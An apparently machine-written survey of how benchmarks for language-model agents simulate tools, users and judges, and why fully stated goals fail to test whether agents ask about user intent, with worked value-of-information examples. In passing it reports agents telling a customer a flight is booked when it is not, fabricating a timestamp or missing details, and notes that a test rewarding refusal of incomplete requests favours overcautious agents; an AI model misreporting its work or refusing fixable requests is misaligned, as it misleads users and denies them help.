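# Simulated and real tool execution in benchmarks of language-model agents, and what they miss about user intent

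## What a benchmark puts in place of the tools, the user and the judge

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools. It can look up a record, send a message or change a booking, and it reads the result before choosing the next step. Some agents also talk with the user. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each with a rule for scoring an attempt.

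Many benchmarks don't run the software that agents use at work. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons: experiments on real systems are expensive and risky, the systems hold private data, and nobody can rerun a test under the same conditions. Designers therefore build a stand-in for the software, often another for the user, and use a scoring rule in place of the user's own verdict. A benchmark can be realistic in one of these respects and not in the others, which a single label such as "simulated" or "real" hides.

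### Changing a flight

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. In one kind of case, a customer wants to move to a different flight but holds a basic economy ticket, which the airline's written policy does not allow customers to change.

The agent asks which booking she means. It then looks up the reservation number with a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The reply shows the fare class. The agent checks the policy, tells her that it cannot change the ticket, and offers to cancel it and book a new one. If she agrees, it makes two more calls, which alter the airline's records.

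Every tool call produces a state transition: a change in the test's data, plus the reply that the agent receives. Yao and colleagues treat it as a function that takes the current data *s* and the call *a*, and returns new data *s′* and a reply *o*:

T(s, a) = (s′, o)

For the lookup, *s′* is the same as *s* and only the reply matters. The cancellation changes one reservation. The agent never sees all of *s*, only the parts that appear in the replies.

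What an agent says it did may not match what it actually did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, which is the state of the data at the end. For example, an agent may tell a customer that her flight is booked when the database has no reservation for her.

The automatic score for one attempt is called the reward and is usually 0 or 1. Language models vary from run to run, so Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task. In Anthropic's worked example, an agent with a 75% success rate succeeds in all three of three attempts about 42% of the time.

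### The choices a designer makes

Artificial tools, one of four kinds of tools, are generated functions or fixed rules with a computable right answer. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) presents FuncBenchGen, where the agent must chain functions with random names to compute a number. Artificial tools can also have familiar labels. In a calendar task from *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026), the user wants to move a dentist's appointment to 4 PM, but no calendar exists. The search function returns a preset event identifier, the test program adds it to the task's state, and any call without a preset output returns an error.

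Emulated tools have no service behind them either, but a language model or imitation code makes up the reply to each call, as in the safety benchmark ToolEmu. Sandboxed tools, which τ-bench uses, are working code that reads and changes a made-up database. Live tools reach an outside service. *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) connects agents to Google Maps, GitHub, Yahoo Finance and other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between models and outside tools.

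Some benchmarks replace the user with a complete written goal, which the agent receives at the start and cannot ask about. Others simulate the user with a second language model, which plays the customer from a description, message by message. The user can also be a real person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to replace τ-bench's simulated customer on 165 tasks.

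A benchmark may judge an agent by comparing its calls with a required list, comparing the final data or answer with a correct one, or asking a language model or the user for a verdict. Designers often combine these methods. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts an attempt as a success only if the agent made every essential call, in a permitted order, and left the data in the right state. A language model grades the agent's honesty separately. Code checks are cheap and repeatable but can reject a valid solution that their author did not foresee. Language models handle open-ended work better, but their verdicts vary and need calibration against human judgments, which are slow and expensive to collect.

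| Benchmark | Tools | User | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FuncBenchGen | Artificial: generated functions | Complete written goal | Compares the final number |
| ToolEmu | Emulated: a language model writes the replies | Written instruction | A language model's opinion |
| ToolSandbox | Mostly sandboxed, a few live | Simulated user | Compares key calls and data along the way |
| τ-bench | Sandboxed | Simulated user | Compares the final database and looks for required facts in the agent's messages |
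| MCP-Universe | Live | Complete written goal | Code checks the format and content of the result |
| Human study on τ-bench | Sandboxed | People playing a described customer | τ-bench's own check, plus a survey of the participants |

Other classifications make similar distinctions. Yang and colleagues compare 14 benchmarks by user simulation, evaluation protocol and environment. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) also separates environment fidelity from scoring method, but none of its six axes covers who plays the user.

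### ToolSandbox: a text message with the phone service off

*TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2025) has 34 tools and 1,032 test scenarios built around everyday tasks such as sending messages, setting reminders and changing phone settings. In one scenario, the user wants to send a text while the phone's cellular service is off. The agent has to ask for the missing details, find the recipient in the contacts and try to send the message, which fails with a connection error. The user never mentioned the cellular setting, so the agent has to infer from the error that it must turn the service on and try again. In a harder version, low-battery mode prevents the agent from turning the service on.

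Tools like these are stateful, so the effect of a call depends on what earlier calls have changed. A preset reply like the calendar one cannot test this properly unless its author foresaw each combination of calls.

In place of the judge, Lu and colleagues wrote milestones, which are events that must happen, and minefields, which are events that must not. Here the milestones include the changed cellular setting, a correct contact search, and a stored message with exactly the right number and roughly the right text. The scoring program finds the best match between the milestones and what the agent did, allowing any order that respects the milestones' dependencies, and gives a score from 0 to 1. If a minefield event happens, the score is 0. In one scenario the agent needs the current time but has no tool for finding it, and GPT-4 scored 0 because it made up a timestamp.

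GPT-4o plays the user and sometimes makes mistakes. When the researchers gave it only the user's goal, it invented information in 12.4% of conversations and failed to follow instructions in 6.2%. Telling it what the user should and should not know, and adding example dialogues, reduced these rates to about 7% and 0.8%. The rates measure one part of simulator fidelity, which is how closely a simulated user or tool matches what it stands for. They show how well GPT-4o follows its instructions, but a simulated user could follow its instructions perfectly and still not behave like a real customer.

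### What the word "real" covers

τ-bench's tools actually execute. Each one is a Python function that reads or rewrites a database, and a reservation that the agent cancels stays cancelled for the rest of the attempt. But the database's 500 airline customers and 2,000 reservations are fictional, and a language model plays the customer who talks to the agent.

MCP-Universe gives the agent working connections to outside services but no user to talk to, so the agent couldn't ask for a traveller's budget if the task left it out.

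In the study by Zhou and colleagues, real people followed written instructions to role-play customers of the same made-up airline and shop. One participant, for instance, was told to book a one-way trip from New York to Seattle. The phrasing and any impatience were the participant's own, but the goal was assigned. The study is therefore good evidence about how people talk to an agent, but much weaker evidence about how they work out what they want from it.

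Technical papers also use "real" loosely. *Gecko* (2026), which presents a simulation environment for improving agents' tool calls, refers to the "real databases" of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The phrase makes sense as a contrast with Gecko's simulated tools, but those databases are themselves part of a test.

The word "live" also needs care, because a benchmark can take its tasks from live tools but score agents on recorded ones. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks by letting an agent explore 121 live servers, then scores other agents against a recording of those servers so that every model gets the same data. An agent that makes a call with no counterpart in the recording gets an error, even if the live server would have answered. Any server that can write data runs in a sandbox throughout.

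The judge in τ-bench is a scoring program that, by Yao and colleagues' account, compares the final database with the correct one. The agent has little choice about what to change, but it can look things up in any order and has a good deal of choice about how to reach the correct end state. Lu and colleagues therefore misdescribe the benchmark when they write that it "requires agent action to match a single predetermined sequence".

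### Three things people call ambiguity

The way a benchmark judges the agent limits how it can simulate the user. Comparing databases works only if exactly one final database is correct. Yao and colleagues therefore revised each customer's instructions until they were certain that "no ambiguities exist". In their example, if the instructions don't state a payment method, the simulated customer might choose a different one on each run. The agent still has to ask questions, because the customer does not reveal everything at once, but the answers that matter are already fixed in the instructions.

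This kind of ambiguity comes from **facts the user knows but has not said**. The passenger knows which card should get the refund, and the agent can find out with one question. Until it asks, her request is underspecified, because more than one action could be the right one. Such requests seem to be common. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort 1,000 logged conversations between people and language models. It placed 22.6% of them in one of six categories of non-ideal user behaviour, and underspecification was the most frequent. The logs don't record whether the user had the missing detail in mind, so the category probably includes some of the other kinds of ambiguity too.

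Then there are **trade-offs the user settles only on seeing the options**. Suppose the passenger rules out departures before nine, and then sees that the seven o'clock flight costs half as much. She could not have said in advance how much money an early start was worth to her. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, work through a similar case with restaurants. A traveller asks for a rating of at least 3.8, but would accept 3.3 if meals averaged under $30. The request as written excludes every such restaurant. To let them in, the agent has to replace the condition *c* with a longer one:

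c or (c⁻ and d)

Here *c⁻* is the relaxed rating and *d* is the low price that makes up for it. Asking the traveller how low a rating she would take doesn't help much, because her answer depends on what is on offer. Preference negotiation, in which the agent reports what is possible and the user revises or ranks what she wants, helps more. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on travel tasks with a simulated user and the same limit on replies. They scored each revised request from 0 to 100 on how well the plans it allowed matched the plans the user would accept. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, showing concrete plans beat asking about preferences by 9.7 points. Their simulated user has a fixed verdict on every possible plan from the start but can't state the rule behind those verdicts.

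With **wishes the user has not yet formed**, even the user's verdict is still missing. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) notes that "the user may not yet know either." *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who wants a personal essay with a "unique" tone but cannot say which tone. They find one draft too emotional and the next too distant, and realise only after several more turns that the essay should be restrained but still revealing.

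Kim and colleagues model this with a set of wishes that grows during the conversation. A simulated user may start with "an animal", move to "a pet" when a draft contains a dog, and later arrive at "a cat". The user can voice only the wishes already in the set, so a user who has reached "a pet" cannot answer "what type of pet?", but a draft or suggestion with a cat in it can lead the user to add "a cat". When the researchers instructed a small Llama model to support this discovery, it mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users could not answer. Its discovery score on a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%.

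Even this simulator has an answer key, a tree of possible wishes that the researchers derive from a finished story, article or drawing. They acknowledge that they model how users discover wishes, not how they construct them, so the agent can bring out only what the user already leans towards. They also assume that users never drop a wish once they have found it.

People planning actual trips are less orderly. For *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight travellers and nine professional travel agents. They found that people's constraints and preferences emerged as they explored options, then shifted as they weighed them against each other. The same conversation could include both unsettled trade-offs and unformed wishes. The travel agents drew out preferences, pointed to conflicts and helped clients negotiate them, whereas the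 AI tools that the travellers tried tended to rush to an itinerary. The travellers tried those tools in the summer of 2024, so this criticism may no longer hold, but the findings about how they made decisions do not depend on which tools they used.

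## Why a fully stated goal leaves the agent nothing to ask

The standard formal model of planning does not include a user. *PLANET*, a survey of planning benchmarks (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), describes planning as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. The agent sees the current state and looks for the actions that bring the highest total reward. In practice it may lack information about the world, such as how bad the traffic will be, but the reward is part of the problem from the start. If two travellers want different things from the same airline, they present two different problems, and the task description determines which one the agent faces.

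An agent has a reason to ask the user something only if it doesn't know the reward. Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* described this situation long before language-model agents existed. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see part of the state and has to infer it. Here the hidden part is what the user wants. Answering questions takes the user time and effort, and some of her preferences affect the decision much more than others, so the agent also has to plan what to ask.

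### The value of a question

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this idea to language-model agents. A request has several possible readings, and each reading *θ* is something the user might want. The agent's belief *b(θ)* is the probability it gives to each. *U(θ, a)* is how good action *a* would be if *θ* were the true intent. If the agent acts now, the best it can expect is

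V(b) = the highest value, over all actions a, of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

Suppose it asks a question *q* first. Each possible answer would change its belief to some *b′*, and it would then choose the best action for *b′*. The value of information is the expected improvement:

VoI(q) = the average of V(b′) over the possible answers − V(b)

The agent should ask if this exceeds *c*, the cost of the question to the user. Otherwise it should act.

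The idea is much older than language models. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces it to papers by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. It also cites Rao and Daumé, who in 2018 ranked clarification questions by the expected value of perfect information. This is the expected value of learning the whole truth, which is an upper limit on the value of any question.

Apart from the burden of asking it, a question can't have negative value for an agent that reasons correctly, because the agent can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this result, which they credit to Howard, in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. They also show that information is worth nothing to an agent that takes the same action whatever it hears. The number of questions an agent asks is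 therefore a poor measure of how well it finds out what people want.

The rule becomes very simple if each reading has exactly one right action, which pays 1, and every other action pays 0. Let *p* be the probability of the likeliest reading. Acting now yields *p*. A question that settles the matter yields 1 before its cost, so it is worth 1 − *p*, and the agent should ask when

1 − p > c

Higher stakes make more questions worthwhile. Dong and colleagues gave a correct guess of an animal a payoff of 1 and a correct medical diagnosis a payoff of 10. If asking a question reduces the payoff by 0.1 and would reveal the answer, the agent should ask about the animal when its probability of guessing correctly is below 0.9, and about the illness when that probability is below 0.99. An agent with one fixed confidence threshold would use the wrong threshold for at least one of these tasks.

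### A better flight

Suppose a traveller asks for "a better flight". Given what the agent knows, there is a 0.6 probability that she means the cheapest and a 0.4 probability that she means the earliest. If the right flight scores 1 and the wrong one scores 0, guessing "cheapest" gives an expected score of 0.6. Asking her first ensures the agent books the right flight, which raises the expected score by 0.4. After a penalty of 0.1 for asking, the agent scores 0.9.

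When a benchmark author states the goal in full, as in "book the cheapest flight," the most likely reading has probability 1, so the value of asking is 0. Acting yields 1.0, and asking first would reduce that by 0.1.

| Request | Acts at once | Asks first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "A better flight" | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| "The cheapest flight" | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The agent that serves this traveller worse scores higher on the written-out version. A benchmark that doesn't penalize questions would give both agents 1.0, and in one without a user, such as MCP-Universe, the agent has nobody to ask. Asking a question never raises the score in any of these cases. A developer who tuned an agent on such scores would have no reason to preserve its habit of asking, and would have some reason to remove it if questions used up time or steps.

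Dong and colleagues wanted to test clarification on WebShop, an online-shopping benchmark, but its instructions were so complete that they left the agent nothing to ask. They therefore deleted details, shortening a request for a red Adidas t-shirt in size medium to a request for a t-shirt.

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, give a lower bound on how much an agent has to learn. Suppose there are *M* equally likely readings, with *M* at least 2, and the agent succeeds only if it identifies the right one. To fail with probability at most *δ*, the information that feedback contributes to its actions must be at least

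log M − h(δ) − δ log(M − 1)

where *h(δ)* is the uncertainty, or entropy, of an event with probability *δ*. With four readings and a 90% success rate, this comes to about 1.4 bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, so a single such answer can't be enough. With only one reading there is nothing to identify, and the required amount is zero. The information needn't come from a question, since an agent could also look at the traveller's past bookings. A written-out goal removes the reason to do that as well.

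### Questions that are not worth asking

Under the same model, the agent should often act without asking. If the cheapest flight is also the earliest, the agent is as unsure as before about what the traveller meant, but it would book the same flight either way. An agent that asked in order to reduce its uncertainty would gain almost a full bit of information, but the answer wouldn't improve the booking.

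In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) build this distinction into their benchmark, Ask2Decide, where agents plan routes, shifts and similar operations, and an operator knows facts missing from the records. They define the value of a hidden fact as the loss that the safest plan can still incur when the agent doesn't know whether the fact holds. This value is zero if the same plan is best either way. In one task, the agent must blend candy for the highest profit. The price of maltose changes the best blend, but a rise in the price of glucose syrup only cuts the profit, so asking about the syrup price is useless when the agent knows the other facts.

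An unreliable answer is worth less too. Suppose the traveller often misunderstands the question and answers correctly only 80% of the time, whichever flight she wants. The agent should still follow her answer, which lets it succeed 80% of the time. The question is then worth 0.2, enough to justify asking. If she is right 65% of the time, the question is worth only 0.05 and the agent should guess instead. At 60%, the agent does just as well by ignoring her answer. In a benchmark, the value of asking therefore depends partly on how accurately the simulated user answers.

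The agent may also be able to act first and let the user correct it. If undoing a wrong booking lowers the payoff by *k*, guessing "cheapest" yields 1 − 0.4*k*, and asking is better only when *k* is above 0.25. A loss that large is plausible for a non-refundable ticket but not for a draft itinerary. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method, which estimates the value of each question, with and without such corrections. When a simulated user could correct the agent's answer, the method asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, even counting the corrections.

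All of this assumes that the user has a true intent for the agent to discover. This holds for facts the user knows but has not said. It holds less well for trade-offs, though the model can handle them by treating a proposal as another action that draws out information. Wishes the user has not yet formed are harder to model because there is no fixed *θ* for the agent to have beliefs about.

### How a ranking can reverse

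Agents differ both in how well they plan and in how well they find out what to plan for. In this illustration, which uses made-up figures, agent A is the better planner and agent B the better listener:

| | Plans correctly, given the goal | Reads intent correctly | Succeeds with users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Agent B | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.765 |

A scores ten points higher than B on a test with fully stated goals, but B scores almost twenty points higher with users. The last column multiplies the other two, which assumes that misreading the intent always leads to failure and that planning skill is the same for every intent.

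The first assumption is too strict, since a traveller who wanted the earliest flight may be content with the cheapest. But B stays ahead unless about two thirds of misreadings are harmless. The result also doesn't depend on multiplying the two rates. However the two kinds of error overlap, A can succeed at most 60% of the time, because that is how often it reads intent correctly. B makes a planning error in 15% of cases and a reading error in 10%, so it succeeds at least 75% of the time. Subtracting 0.1 from B's score in the table for asking one question per task would still leave it ahead, at 0.665. The example does assume that users' goals are about as hard to plan for as the ones in the test.

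Under the two assumptions, B wins whenever the ratio of its intent-reading rate to A's is greater than the ratio of A's planning rate to B's. The planning ratio is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, so B would have needed to read intent correctly only about 67% of the time. As planning scores approach 100%, this ratio approaches 1. If two agents both plan correctly more than 95% of the time, a relative difference of about 5% in their intent-reading rates is enough to reverse their order.

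Tang and colleagues found a reversal of this kind. They gave each first plan a loss from 0, for the best possible plan, to 1, for a plan nobody could carry out. When the researchers supplied every fact, GLM-5.3 Flash did better than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with an average loss of 0.173 against 0.258. When the agents had to get the missing facts from a simulated operator, DeepSeek did better, with 0.819 against GLM's 0.979. GLM asked an average of 0.6 questions per task, and DeepSeek asked 5.9. The two best planners, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, kept their order. These results come from one run on each of 43 tasks, and most of the missing facts concern the operation rather than anyone's preferences, so they illustrate the mechanism but can't show how common reversals are.

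### The case for testing planning alone

A benchmark author can reasonably reply that a planning test is meant to measure planning. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts, and one of its main recommendations is to "measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". It advises measuring each component of an ability separately. One of its examples is agentic capability, which includes recognising the user's intent.

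Benchmarks use a written goal and a computable result because they make failures much easier to trace. Suppose an agent succeeds with 57% of users. It might plan correctly 95% of the time and read intent correctly 60% of the time, or the other way round. Its developers would need to improve how it reads intent in the first case and how it plans in the second, but they couldn't tell from the combined score which case they had. A simulated user adds another source of error, because the agent may fail when the simulator answers wrongly.

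Even a test of how well agents ask questions needs this kind of isolation. Tang and colleagues could attribute most of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures to missing information only because they had also run it with every fact supplied, which lowered its average loss from 0.603 to 0.029. On one set of large tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did badly even with every fact supplied (a loss of 0.59), so better questions alone would not have been enough there.

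Planning also seems necessary for serving users, both to carry out the task and to decide what to ask. To judge whether a question is worth asking, an agent must plan what it would do after each possible answer. An agent that can't tell that the price of maltose changes the blend has no good reason to ask about it. If an agent always fails when it misreads the user's intent, and nobody corrects it, its success rate with users can't exceed its planning score, so a low planning score is enough to rule it out.

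A high score on fully stated problems doesn't show that a model can tell what to ask when a fact is missing. In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) removed a necessary fact from logic, maths and other problems, and had models choose from a list the question that would recover it. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking could solve at least one complete version of every logic problem, yet it chose a correct question only 37% of the time. Across the benchmark's four sets of problems, the rank correlation between solving the complete problem and choosing the right question was modest, from 0.22 to 0.40. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability may be necessary but not sufficient for asking well.

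Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the best of them already scored above 90% on the school maths problems, so the low scores don't show how current models would do. Later work has still found a gap between the two abilities. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), a follow-up to *QuestBench*, models mistook an incomplete logic problem for a complete one less than 1% of the time, but they struggled to identify which facts were missing. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was set above "low". The model seemed to use the extra reasoning to write a better answer to the request as written.

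A planning score is a good guide to an agent's usefulness when requests arrive complete, for instance because another program writes them or a form collects every detail that matters. It is also a good guide when the plausible readings of a request call for the same action, or when users can easily correct a wrong result. The score can also guide a choice between two agents if they read intent about equally well, or if they differ more in planning than in reading intent. A planning test with fully stated goals can't show whether they differ more in planning, because it doesn't measure how well either agent reads intent. Bean and colleagues ask benchmark authors to state which aspects of an ability they have left out. For these tests, that would mean saying that the scores compare agents only on goals they already know.

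## Planning tests built from artificial tools

A planning test that states the whole goal doesn't need a user, but real tools can still cause problems. A service may be down during the test, or the agent may have seen the tasks and answers in training. Artificial tools avoid both problems, and those in FuncBenchGen are about as artificial as tools can be.

### How FuncBenchGen builds a task

The program starts by drawing a graph of functions, in which an arrow from one function to another means that the second can use the first one's output. The arrows never form a loop, so a workable order of calls always exists. The agent receives a list of functions, one or more starting values and the name of a variable whose value it must find, but not the graph. The prompt also contains the sentence "You have all the information you need to get the correct result."

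Function names are random strings such as func_yep, so the agent has to work out from the descriptions which functions belong together. Each input and output has a type and a subtype, also random strings, and one function's output fits another's input only if both type and subtype match. Maekawa and colleagues found the problem too easy when they linked functions by the names of their variables. Matching types is also closer to real software, where two functions may use different names for the same kind of data.

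Every variable has a fixed three-digit value. A function returns its correct output only if the agent passes the right inputs. If the agent passes any other numbers, the function returns a random wrong value without an error message.

The designer sets the number of functions the solution requires, the length of the longest chain among them (the depth), and the number of distractors. A connected distractor accepts the output of a required function but contributes nothing to the target, while a disconnected distractor has no link to the required functions.

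Here is a small task of this kind, with made-up values. The agent knows that the variable mfmjsy is 731.

| Function | Input | Output | Correct value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| func_yep | mfmjsy | type beo, subtype dej | 248 |
| func_ayj | type beo, subtype dej | the target | 905 |
| func_kol (distractor) | type beo, subtype dej | type wdc, subtype hix | 417 |

The agent should call func_yep with 731, which returns 248, and then call func_ayj with 248, which returns 905.

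Suppose the agent passes the old value, 731, to func_ayj instead. The function accepts any whole number, so it runs and returns, say, 362, which looks as plausible as 905. Unless the agent realises that it used the wrong input, it reports 362 and fails the task.

The distractor also accepts 248. Calling it is harmless in itself, but it uses up one of the agent's four calls (the limit is twice the number required) and leaves 417 in the agent's history, where the agent may later mistake it for something useful. GPT-5 made this kind of mistake in a longer task that Maekawa and colleagues traced. On its fifth call it got the right value from a required function. It then called two distractors, and on its ninth call it passed on a number from one of them instead of the right value.

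Real software can fail silently too, but its output often contains more clues. If an agent sends a booking service the wrong hotel code, it may get back a hotel in the wrong city, which it can notice. A wrong three-digit number in FuncBenchGen contains no such clue, so an agent that tracks values carelessly will probably do worse there than with most real tools.

### What went wrong for models in 2025

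Maekawa and colleagues tested seven models, all from 2025. These are the success rates for four of them:

| Model | 5 required functions | 10 required | 20 required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.5% | 13.8% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

Each rate is an average over tasks with up to 40 distractors and a range of depths, with five graphs for every combination. The three columns cover 200, 450 and 500 tasks, respectively.

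GPT-5's steep fall could come mostly from small error rates adding up over more calls, without its planning becoming much worse as the tasks grew. If every required call succeeded independently with the same probability, a score of 72.5% over five calls would imply a success rate of about 94% per call, and a score of 15.0% over 20 calls would imply about 91%. The calculation is rough because an agent can repeat a failed call.

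The shape of the graph also affected success. On tasks requiring ten functions, GPT-5 succeeded almost 90% of the time when nine of them fed directly into the last, and less than 30% of the time when the graph's depth was between four and eight. Every model did worse with connected distractors, but GPT-5 did slightly better with disconnected ones than with none. Distractors can't explain most of the drop in success on long tasks, since GPT-5 solved only 14.0% of the 20-function tasks that had none.

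The test program logs every call, so it can sort the errors automatically. In 79.6% of GPT-5's faulty calls, the function needed a value that the agent had not yet obtained. In the other 20.4%, the agent had a value for the variable but gave the function a wrong one. GPT-5 never called a nonexistent function or supplied the wrong number of inputs.

Maekawa and colleagues then changed the functions so that each reply also listed every value found so far, including any wrong ones. Although this gave the agent no new information, GPT-5's success rate on tasks with five required functions rose from 62.5% to 81.3% (going by the design, from 50 to 65 of 80 tasks). The starting rate is below 72.5% because this experiment left out the disconnected distractors, which are easier to ignore. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or did slightly worse. For GPT-5, at least, much of what looked like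 poor planning was a failure to keep track of values, which a small change to the software around the model corrected.

These tests used the August 2025 version of GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. At the minimal setting, it solved fewer than 20% of the five-function tasks that had distractors. Megagon Labs, which built the benchmark, later published a summary, *When Strong LLMs Fail at Tool Use*, that repeats the GPT-5 figures and adds no newer models. Because the scores come from 2025 models at particular settings, they are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

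### CostBench and the cheapest plan

*CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can find the cheapest plan that reaches the right result. Each task involves choosing a traveller's destination, transport, place to stay, attraction, restaurant or somewhere to shop. The agent records the traveller's preferences, searches for candidates, filters them in one or more steps and selects the final option.

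An atomic tool carries out one of these steps. A composite tool carries out several consecutive steps in a single call. The test program gives each atomic tool a random cost between 15 and 25 units. A composite tool costs the sum of its parts plus a small random amount, which can be negative. Take a task with only three steps and these invented costs:

| Path | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Decide, then search, then select | 18.0 + 22.0 + 20.0 = 60.0 |
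| Decide and search together, then select | 39.9 + 20.0 = 59.9 |
| Decide, then search and select together | 18.0 + 42.2 = 60.2 |

The middle path is the cheapest. An agent that calls the three atomic tools gets the same answer and so completes the task, but it doesn't match the cheapest path.

The test program finds that path with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. Each point in the network is the set of data the agent has obtained so far, and each tool call leads to a larger set. If two paths cost the same, the one with fewer calls counts as correct.

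Task completion and exact match to the cheapest path gave very different pictures of the same models:

| Model | Right answer, 5 steps | Cheapest path, 5 steps | Right answer, 8 steps | Cheapest path, 8 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 96% | 92% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 84% | 91% | 35% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89% | 33% | 89% | 2% |

Longer tasks have many more possible paths. The agent can either join each pair of neighbouring steps in a composite tool or keep them apart, which gives 2^(N−1) combinations for *N* steps. Qian and colleagues exclude the tool that does everything at once, leaving 15 paths for five steps and 127 for eight. They prompt the agent to list every path and add up the costs, and the models that listed a larger share of the paths did better.

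However, missing the cheapest path added very little to the total cost, which was about 100 units for five steps. A simple rule that always takes the tool with the lowest cost per step found the cheapest path in only 11% of tasks, but on average it spent just 0.27 units more than necessary, a difference of about 0.3% that would not matter to a traveller. Exact match is a reasonable test of whether an agent compares its options carefully, but it greatly exaggerates how much the agent overspends. When Qian and colleagues made the cost differences larger, the models found the cheapest path more often.

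GPT-5's scores on the five-step tasks also show that an agent can get an exact match without meeting the traveller's preferences. GPT-5 followed the cheapest path more often than it gave the right answer, so in at least 3% of its runs it followed that path to a wrong answer. This can happen because the preferences matter only at the start, when the agent enters them. If the agent misreads them, it can still follow the cheapest path in every later step.

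Each request conveys all of those preferences, so the agent can get them wrong only by misreading it and has no reason to ask the traveller for more information. Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o write each request from four settings, such as the type and price level of transport. They instructed it to avoid the exact labels, so that "luxury" might become a remark that money is no concern, but also to rule out any misunderstanding. Three researchers who read 200 of the requests recovered the settings with 95% to 98% accuracy.

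### Four disruptions

CostBench can also change the situation while the agent is working. It can block a tool that the agent tries to use or replace the traveller's preferences, and it announces both changes. It can also alter all the costs or remove some of the composite tools without announcing it. The goal always remains reachable.

Changes in cost lowered scores the most. GPT-5's rate of exact matches fell by about 20 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by almost 40. In the hardest version, GPT-5 matched the cheapest path only 35% of the time. Blocking a tool reduced both models' scores by only about 5 to 10 points, even though it changed the best path more than the new costs did. This is probably because a blocked tool produces a message, whereas an agent has to notice a change in costs for itself.

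The "preference change" tests only the easiest part of dealing with a traveller who changes her mind. The program takes new preferences from another request for the same kind of task and gives them to the agent. The agent then has to replan, which is a useful skill, but it doesn't have to suspect that anything has changed or find out what the traveller wants now. The change also doesn't depend on what the agent has found, whereas a real traveller might give up her plan to fly because the agent showed her a cheaper train.

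In an appendix, Qian and colleagues write that a simulation driven by an algorithm "bypasses the core challenge of user-intent understanding", including ambiguity and negotiation. They mean the program that calculates the cheapest path, and they argue that this is why language models need their own benchmark. But CostBench shares most of the limitation, because its requests are unambiguous by design and there is no traveller to negotiate with.

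### Broken tools and impossible tasks

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has no user, but it tests more than the search for a correct path. It contains 4,209 cases in 22 domains, and some cases include images or video. The agent writes a complete plan or predicts the next few actions in a recorded attempt. No tools run, and a language model grades the result using a reference solution. These grades are less certain than a comparison of numbers, but the cases are closer to ordinary requests.

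To test how models recover from a broken tool, Sun and colleagues made an important tool return an error and added a substitute to the tool list. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released in 2025, switched to the substitute in 76% to 78% of the 300 cases. GPT-4o did so in only 42% and more often used some other tool for a different action. Gemini 2.5 Flash tried the broken tool again in 24%.

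They also altered 100 solvable tasks to make 400 impossible ones, for which the only correct response was to refuse. The rates of refusal depended heavily on what made the task impossible:

| Model | Contradictory demands | Missing information | Necessary tool removed | Image unavailable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |

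All three models were much better at recognising a contradiction in the request than at noticing missing information. Sun and colleagues found that models often invented the missing detail. An agent has to notice a gap before it can ask about it, so these cases come close to testing whether an agent knows when to ask. But the test expects the agent to refuse, when the helpful response to a traveller who forgets to give a date is usually to ask for it. An agent that refused every incomplete request would get full marks in this column, even though users would find it very annoying.

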